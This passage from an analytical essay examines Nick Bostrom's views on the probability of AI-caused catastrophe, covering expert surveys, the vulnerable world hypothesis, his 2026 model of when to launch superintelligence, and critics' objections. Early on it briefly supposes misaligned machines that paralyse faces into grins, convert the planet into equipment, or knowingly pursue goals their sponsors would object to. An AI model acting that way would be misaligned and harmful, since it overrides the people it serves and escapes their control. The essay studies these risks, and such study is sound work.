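Quillette's *‘Superintelligence,’ Ten Years On* (2024) objects that catastrophe is easy to imagine, but many things have to go wrong, and keep going wrong, before it happens. A scenario can be improbable as a whole even if every step seems believable. If catastrophe requires five steps and each has an 80 percent chance given the ones before it, the probability of all five is about 33 percent. At 50 percent each, it is about 3 percent.

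The reply is that safety may also require a long chain of successes. Bostrom describes several failures that would each be enough to cause a catastrophe. A machine told to make people smile might paralyse their faces into permanent grins, and one with a harmless task might convert the planet into equipment for carrying it out. Such a failure could happen at most once, because nobody would be left in a position to try again. If there were five independent ways to fail, each with a 20 percent chance, the probability of at least one failure would be about 67 percent. The number of steps therefore doesn't show how likely catastrophe is unless someone also defends a probability for each step and explains how the steps depend on one another. For instance, a hurried race to develop AI could cause several safeguards to fail together.

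Bostrom's case is weaker when it moves from possible goals to probable ones. The orthogonality thesis establishes at most that a superintelligence could have a goal indifferent to human welfare, not how often engineers would produce one. To argue that such goals are likely, Bostrom says that simple goals are easier to build. This applies better to a machine whose programmers write its goal by hand than to today's language models, which learn a great deal about human values from text before anyone trains them to behave in a particular way. But a machine can know what people value without caring about it. The machine with the electrodes, for example, may know that its sponsor would object. The argument gives good reason to think that building superintelligence without solving the control problem would be dangerous, but it does not establish whether the probability of catastrophe is closer to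 20 percent or 90 percent.

### A survey of AI experts

The book does report percentages for good and bad outcomes, but they come from other people. Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, describe a survey that they sent to four groups in 2012 and 2013. Bostrom had already used the results in *Superintelligence*, which gives these response figures:

| Group | Invited | Answered | Response rate |
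|---|---|---|---|
| Participants in a 2011 conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 88 | 43 | 49% |
| Participants in two 2012 conferences on human-like general AI and its risks | 111 | 72 | 65% |
| Members of the Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence | 250 | 26 | 10% |
| The 100 most-cited authors in AI | 100 | 29 | 29% |
| Total | 549 | 170 | 31% |

One question was about the long-term effect on humanity of "human-level machine intelligence", meaning a machine that can do most human jobs at least as well as a typical person. Respondents divided 100 percent probability among five outcomes, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (existential catastrophe)". The average probability for the worst outcome was 17.2 percent in the whole sample and 7.6 percent among the most-cited authors. Müller and Bostrom put the whole sample's combined probability for this outcome and the milder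 "on balance bad" at about one in three. These probabilities are conditional on people achieving human-level machine intelligence, and they have no end date.

They are also the respondents' probabilities, not Bostrom's. In the book he calls his own outlook "more polarized" than theirs. He thinks an extremely good or extremely bad outcome is somewhat more likely than a more balanced one. If he means the two extremes together, he gives them a little over half of his probability. He does not say how he divides it between them, so his remark would fit 50 percent for extremely good and 5 percent for extremely bad, or the reverse.

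The main objection to the survey, as to the 2008 Oxford poll, is that it may have selected for worried people. Of the 170 answers, 115 came from the philosophy conference and the two conferences on general AI. The headline figure depends heavily on who was surveyed. The blog post *Updated Look At Long-Term AI Risks* puts the average at around 20 percent for people in philosophy of AI and other speculative fields, and around 7 percent for ordinary technical researchers. If the two groups had equal weight, the average would be about 13.5 percent.

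The people who replied may also have held different views from those who didn't. Müller and Bostrom tried to prevent this by asking people in their invitation letter to answer "even (or especially)" if they thought the exercise misguided. But they also announced in the letter that Bostrom would use the results in his forthcoming book, which could have put sceptics off. Among the 100 most-cited authors, 71 did not answer. If their estimates would have averaged 1 percent, the average for all 100 would be about 3 percent. If they would have averaged 15 percent, it would be about 13 percent. Bostrom warns against reading much into the results and draws only the weak conclusion that a wide range of outcomes, including human extinction, may have a significant chance of occurring.

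*AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, a page from If Anyone Builds It that collects such opinions, cites a later survey, conducted in 2022, of 738 people from two leading machine-learning conferences. Forty-eight percent of respondents saw at least a 10 percent chance of an extremely bad outcome such as human extinction. The average estimate was therefore at least 4.8 percent, even if everyone else answered zero. Serious concern evidently extended beyond philosophers and futurists, although this survey too included only people who chose to answer.

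*1 in 5 experts believe artificial intelligence will pose an existential threat* (2015), a post on the security company Sophos' blog, reported the earlier survey's average probability as if it were a share of experts. If every respondent gave a probability of 17 percent, the average would be 17 percent, but none of them would expect a catastrophe. The post also gives the number of experts surveyed as 550, which is roughly the number invited.

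### Lectures and interviews

Journalists who covered the book mostly heard warnings without probabilities. Miles, in *AI Could Doom The Human Race Within A Century, Oxford Professor Says*, presents two futures, one in which AI cures disease and hunger and one in which it takes over and may kill everyone. The headline includes a time horizon, but its only indication of likelihood is the word "could". Khatchadourian (2015) observes in *The Doomsday Invention*, a profile for *The New Yorker*, that Bostrom "rarely makes concrete predictions".

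The one possible exception is second-hand. About nine years after the book came out, a commenter on an internet forum recalled Bostrom saying "less than 50% risk of doom" in a lecture about the book. The commenter did not say what question Bostrom was answering, whether "doom" meant extinction or any existential catastrophe, or whether the figure assumed that someone builds superintelligence. Even if the quotation is accurate, it gives only an upper limit, so his estimate could have been 5 percent or 45 percent. It also does not conflict with his 2002 minimum of 25 percent, because that figure covered every cause of catastrophe.

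Another comment in the same discussion suggests that in 2014 Bostrom put the probability of doom below 20 percent. This claim is also second-hand, and the illustrative 20 percent in his endnote would not support it. Neither comment is reliable enough to use as his estimate.

*The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) returned to dangers from technology in general. It compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most of the balls so far have been beneficial or mixed, but a future one might be black, meaning a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Nuclear weapons that anyone could make at home would be an example. According to the hypothesis, continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world becomes much better at preventing individuals and states from causing mass harm.

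As in the argument about AI, a grave outcome is the default unless some condition is met. Bostrom leaves open whether the hypothesis is true and gives no probability for it, though he thinks nobody should be at all confident that it is false. The hypothesis is also about devastation rather than existential catastrophe. He defines devastation as something at least as bad as the death of 15 percent of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in global output that lasts over a decade. Humanity might recover from either, so even a proof of the hypothesis would not directly give a probability of existential catastrophe.

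By 2023 he had also begun to worry about the opposite mistake. He told the British website UnHerd that he welcomed the growing attention to AI's dangers but feared that it might go too far and that people might never build advanced AI at all. He gave no figure for AI catastrophe. In 2014, by contrast, he had thought there was almost no chance that everyone would hold back. This new fear makes his P(doom) harder to state. A permanent ban on advanced AI would remove the danger of extinction by superintelligence, but Bostrom counts permanent stagnation as an existential catastrophe, so the ban could itself be one if the best futures require superintelligence.

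In 2024 Bostrom discussed his changing views with the podcast host Liv Boeree. According to a listener's paraphrase, his estimate of the total risk had risen, at least when he included causes other than AI. The listener connected this with the vulnerable world hypothesis. The paraphrase contains no numbers. The estimate covered all causes, so it was not conditional on anyone building superintelligence, and it does not show whether his estimate for AI alone had risen or fallen.

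The listener reported that Bostrom now expected AI somewhat sooner and found slow and medium-speed transitions to superintelligence more credible than before, relative to fast ones. An earlier arrival would increase the risk by leaving less time to solve the control problem. A slower transition would reduce it by giving people more opportunity to notice mistakes and by making it harder for one machine to gain the decisive lead that the default argument starts from.

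## The 2026 paper on how much AI risk is worth accepting

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), Bostrom asks how likely an AI catastrophe would have to be for people now alive to be better off refusing superintelligence or waiting for a safer version. He tries probabilities from 1 to 99 percent without endorsing any of them as an estimate.

The working paper partly answers people who want to stop AI development, such as Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, whose 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* calls for a global ban. Bostrom replies that one could equally say "if nobody builds it, everyone dies", since about 170,000 people die every day and superintelligence might cure diseases and reverse ageing. He therefore compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who is considering a dangerous operation, rather than to someone playing Russian roulette, which anyone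 can safely decline to play. The operation could kill the patient at once, but without it the disease will eventually kill them. If the patient can wait, a better surgeon may turn up.

### Whose interests count

A person-affecting view counts only the interests of people who already exist, while an impersonal view also counts people who might exist in the future. Bostrom's 2013 argument about 10^16 future lives was impersonal. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), he adopts the person-affecting view, on which human extinction is bad because some eight billion people die early, and the loss of all later generations does not make it worse. He leaves the impersonal analysis for future work, which he told readers of the paper's forum copy "might never get done". He also sets aside what he calls "arcane" considerations, including his own simulation argument and the moral status of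 digital minds.

By P(doom) he means the probability that AI causes human extinction, which is narrower than existential catastrophe.

### The 97 percent threshold

The simplest model compares launching superintelligence immediately with never launching it. Bostrom assumes that people have 40 years left on average without it. If the launch succeeds, he assumes that everyone's yearly risk of death falls to that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07 percent. At that constant rate a person would live another 1,400 years on average. If x is the probability that the launch kills everyone, it raises life expectancy when

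(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40, so x < 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97 percent

At a risk of 97 percent, expected remaining life is 0.03 × 1,400, or 42 years, slightly more than the 40 years people would have otherwise, even though everyone dies at once in 97 cases out of 100.

The general formula uses yearly death rates, m0 before superintelligence and m1 after a successful launch, and weights for the quality of life before and after, q0 and q1:

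x < 1 − (q0 × m1) / (q1 × m0)

| Life expectancy after success | Life as good as now | Twice as good | Ten times as good |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,400 years | 97.1% | 98.6% | 99.7% |
| 60 years | 33.3% | 66.7% | 93.3% |

The lower row applies if superintelligence adds only 20 years to life expectancy, perhaps because ageing proves too hard to reverse. If quality of life does not improve, the threshold drops to a third.

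The 97 percent threshold also depends on valuing a year of life many centuries away as much as next year. Bostrom discounts future years only in his later models, but the same reasoning applies here. At a discount rate of 3 percent a year, 1,400 expected years are worth about 33 present years and 40 are worth about 18, which lowers the threshold to about 44 percent.

### How long to wait

Bostrom then lets people choose when to launch. Waiting gives researchers time to make the system safer, but people keep dying in the meantime. If the initial risk is p0 and safety work reduces it at a continuous rate r, the delay that maximises life expectancy is

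t* = (1/r) × ln[p0 × (m0 + r) / (m0 − m1)]

or zero if the formula gives a negative number. Suppose the risk is now 20 percent and falls by a tenth each year. Another year of work would cut it by about 2 percentage points. In Bostrom's model, though, a person has a 2.5 percent chance of dying during that year, and so of missing a launch that has an 80 percent chance of success. This also costs about 2 points, so 20 percent is close to the level at which waiting stops being worthwhile. The exact level is 18.6 percent. Someone who starts at 50 percent should wait 9.4 years for the risk to fall that far.

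That stopping point depends heavily on how fast safety work lowers the risk. If the risk halves every year, it is best to launch once it has fallen to about 3 percent. If the risk falls by only 1 percent a year, it is best to launch while it is still 69 percent, because waiting longer would lower it so little.

Some readers complained that the figure of 1,400 years was arbitrary. Raising it to a million would move the stopping point only from 18.6 to 19.2 percent, so it would not favour launching immediately in nearly every case, as they claimed.

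The assumed death rate matters much more. A constant rate of 2.5 percent a year gives an average of 40 remaining years, but 170,000 deaths a day among eight billion people is about 0.8 percent a year. Real deaths are concentrated in old age, so fewer people would die during a short delay than Bostrom's model implies. At 0.8 percent, the best delay from a starting risk of 50 percent would be about 20 years, with a launch at roughly 6 percent risk. The best delay for people now alive is between 9 and 20 years, because their death rate will rise as they age.

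Some of Bostrom's further assumptions lengthen the best delay, and others shorten it. The table shows the best delay for several cases in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* in which the risk falls by 10 percent a year. Each row keeps the assumptions of the rows above it.

| Assumption added | Starting risk of 20% | Starting risk of 50% |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8 months | 9.4 years |
| Future years discounted at 3% | 2.6 years | 11.3 years |
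| Life after success twice as good | Launch at once | 6.7 years |
| Aversion to risk | 1.1 years | 8.4 years |

Discounting reduces the value of the distant centuries that a successful launch would bring, so there is less reason to hurry. A better life after the launch makes each year of delay a greater loss. Risk aversion matters because ten extra years mean more to someone who would otherwise have 30 left than to someone who would have 1,390. Bostrom points out that few people would accept a coin flip between doubling their remaining life and dying immediately.

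### A pause at the end

In a more elaborate model, safety work speeds up once researchers can study the finished system. In most of Bostrom's scenarios, the risk falls by 5 or 10 percent a year before the system is ready. After that, it falls at a rate of 70 percent a year for about four months and 25 percent a year for the next twelve, then more slowly. If the risk is 50 percent when the system is ready, those sixteen months reduce it to about 26 percent.

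This is why he recommends being "swift to harbor, slow to berth", meaning that developers should reach the capability quickly and then pause before using it widely. In one scenario, the system is five years away and the starting risk is 20 percent. The best plan is to eliminate the five-year wait if possible, then pause for 1.3 years. This result depends on the assumed burst of progress, for which Bostrom gives plausible reasons but no measurements. If researchers learned less from the finished system than he supposes, reaching it sooner would bring less benefit.

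He also warns that, in practice, a pause that comes too early may discredit later ones, and one that governments impose may turn into a permanent ban or push the work into military programmes. He is more favourable to a leading developer using its head start to take extra precautions, because such a pause ends when a competitor catches up.

### The equal weights are not a forecast

In the last model, nobody knows how dangerous the finished system is. The probability of catastrophe could be 1, 5, 20, 50, 80, 95 or 99 percent, and Bostrom gives each value the same weight. He chose the values to cover the whole range, including some he calls "perhaps unrealistically extreme", and weighted them equally only as a neutral starting point for studying safety tests. Their average of 50 percent is therefore not his P(doom).

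In the model, researchers test the system each time their work has cut the risk by another fifth, and the system's chance of failing equals its remaining risk. By the first test, the average risk has fallen from 50 to 40 percent. A pass lowers it to about 24 percent, and a failure raises it to about 64 percent. The best policy is therefore to let the launch date depend on the test results. The average depends on the starting values chosen for the model and is not evidence about the actual risk from AI.

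### From the rule of 2002 to the people of 2026

Bostrom's concern for people now alive dates back to 2002, when he remarked that a long delay could be a disaster for them because they would die before superintelligence arrived. In *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003), he also discussed whether to speed up or slow down the development of superintelligence, and insisted that its designers must give it human-friendly motivations.

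Bostrom's 2002 rule, Maxipok, is to maximise the chance of avoiding existential disaster. It gives no weight to deaths that leave humanity's long-term prospects unchanged. In the earlier example, AI risk starts at 50 percent and falls by a tenth of its current level each year. Suppose, for illustration, that other existential risks amount to 0.1 percent a year and that a successful launch ends them. A follower of Maxipok would then wait about 38 years, until the AI risk was below 1 percent. In Bostrom's person-affecting model, the best delay is 9.4 years, when the AI risk is 19 percent. At that model's death rate, about three in five people now alive would die during the 38-year wait.

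The two recommendations can differ this much even when the facts and probabilities are the same. So the 2026 paper isn't evidence that Bostrom thinks AI is safer than he did when he described catastrophe as a plausible default outcome. He still writes that launching superintelligence "entails substantial risk".

### Objections and replies

In *Full speed ahead!*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström calls the paper an argument for rushing towards superintelligence. Häggström, who counts Bostrom among the greatest influences on his thinking about AI, accuses him of setting up a motte-and-bailey, the tactic of making a bold claim and retreating to a modest one under attack. The bold claim here is that humanity should hurry, and the modest one is that Bostrom merely worked out what follows from one moral view. Häggström fears that policymakers will act on the bold claim.

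Bostrom told critics on the forum that he was not defending the person-affecting view as correct or as his overall position. He thought it might still be one part of a more plausible view, and that its implications were worth working out separately. He added that governments come closer to serving their current citizens than to giving equal weight to everyone who might ever live, so his earlier papers, which took an impersonal view, were even further from ordinary politics than the 2026 paper.

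His defence is reasonable as an account of philosophical method, and the paper states that its analysis does not by itself support any particular policy. But the critics are right about some of the wording. In the conclusion, Bostrom calls surgery "the appropriate analogy" without adding that it is appropriate only on a person-affecting view. He also describes the claim that developing superintelligence reasonably soon would raise individual life expectancy as "clear" in the PDF but "plausible" in the forum copy, though both are labelled version 1.0.

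The surgery analogy is also weak because a patient decides about their own operation. Häggström thinks that nobody should build superintelligence without the informed consent of at least a solid majority of the world's population, and he notes that Bostrom never mentions consent. Bostrom does acknowledge that people's interests conflict, since those who are old, ill or poor have less to lose and should generally prefer an earlier launch. If superintelligence added 20 years to every life, a person with 10 years left would gain at any risk below 67 percent, but a person with 60 years left would gain only if the risk were below 25 percent. Bostrom argues that giving extra weight to the worst off would favour moving faster, but even if that is a fair way to add up interests, it gives the younger person no say.

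Häggström also doubts that people have the preferences the models assume. He expects that most would refuse even a 1 percent chance of universal death in exchange for living to 1,000. He offers no survey to support this, and a forum reader who disagreed cited research by Schubert and colleagues in which participants did not find extinction uniquely bad when asked in the plainest way. Yet even a modest concern for the future would change the results. Another reader modified Bostrom's basic model so that people would give up a tenth of their life expectancy for later generations. With a 50 percent starting risk that falls by a tenth each year, this change lengthens the delay from 9.4 years to almost 20 and cuts the risk at launch from 19 to about 6 percent.

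Other critics said that Bostrom left out fates worse than death, such as permanent servitude under whoever controls the machines. The omission matters even on a person-affecting view. If there were a 10 percent chance of a future as bad as the 1,400-year life is good, the highest acceptable risk of extinction would fall from 97 to 77 percent.

Several readers wanted Bostrom to consider other ways to extend life, including medicine and cryonics, the freezing of people after death in the hope of reviving them. He agreed that progress in either would justify a longer wait, but thought that longevity research had been slow and that few people would choose cryonics. In one scenario he models, with an 80 percent starting risk, a collapse in ordinary mortality lengthens the best pause from 6.3 to 18 years. But he never estimates how likely such a medical advance is, so his main results leave it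 out.

A critic objected to the 97 percent threshold. Bostrom notes that P(doom) could also stand for the expected fraction of humanity that dies. The critic inferred that, under the simple model, it would be just as acceptable to kill 97 percent of people for certain so that the other 3 percent could live 1,400 years. Almost everyone would find that monstrous, yet it is arguably better than a 97 percent risk of human extinction, because the survivors could have descendants.

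Bostrom replied that the model shows only that life expectancy rises under the stated assumptions, not that a 97 percent risk is "acceptable", and that it does not account for how the gains and losses are distributed. He also saw a moral difference between deliberately killing people and allowing a technology to develop. His clarification is correct, but his own table headings include the phrase "Acceptable AI-risk", which made the misreading easy.

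### Interviews and other people's numbers in 2026

In the May 2026 WIRED interview *Nick Bostrom Has a Plan for Humanity's 'Big Retirement'*, Levy asked Bostrom why he had become more optimistic. Bostrom called himself a "fretful optimist", excited about what AI could do for people but aware that it could go wrong. Futurism had already used that label for him in *Philosopher's Groan* in September 2025, before the paper appeared. Bostrom told Levy that the paper covers "only one aspect" of the question. Levy's introduction describes the paper as accepting a "small chance" of annihilation, which understates the argument, since many of the risks in Bostrom's tables are large.

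An episode of the podcast The Most Interesting Thing in AI from the same month, *AI Utopia or Catastrophe?* (2026), advertised Bostrom's reasons for thinking "we should keep building, even at the risk of annihilation". The paper by itself does not support that recommendation.

Bostrom gives no P(doom) of his own in the paper or the WIRED interview. He told Levy that life expectancy would seem to go up if people develop AI, "even if it is quite risky". Under the simple model's assumptions, this implies only that he puts the chance of extinction below 97 percent.

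Other public figures have been more specific. In September 2026 the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from the AI company Anthropic and warned that people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Gilman (2026) reports in *Immanentizing the Eschaton, Nerd Edition* that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, supported Coxon and put the odds of extinction this decade above 10 percent.

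Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* collected further estimates that month. The safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy had put the probability of doom at 99.99 percent and Elon Musk at about 20 percent, while Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had given 10 to 25 percent for a catastrophic outcome. Yann LeCun, the founder of AMI Labs, gave no percentage but thought doom much less likely than a nuclear holocaust. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI, gave 10 to 20 percent and said that anyone who offers such a number is "really just making a wild guess". Axios notes that "doom" can also include the collapse of civilisation or a loss of human control. Hubinger's figure covers only a few years, while most of the others have no date.

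Even if all the guesses referred to extinction at launch, they would affect the timing of launch less than the choice of whose interests count. In Bostrom's basic model, with risk falling by a tenth each year, someone who puts the initial risk at 10 percent should launch immediately, and someone who puts it at 25 percent should wait about three years. A follower of Maxipok, assuming the same illustrative 0.1 percent annual risk from other dangers, would wait about 22 years at 10 percent and 31 years at 25 percent.
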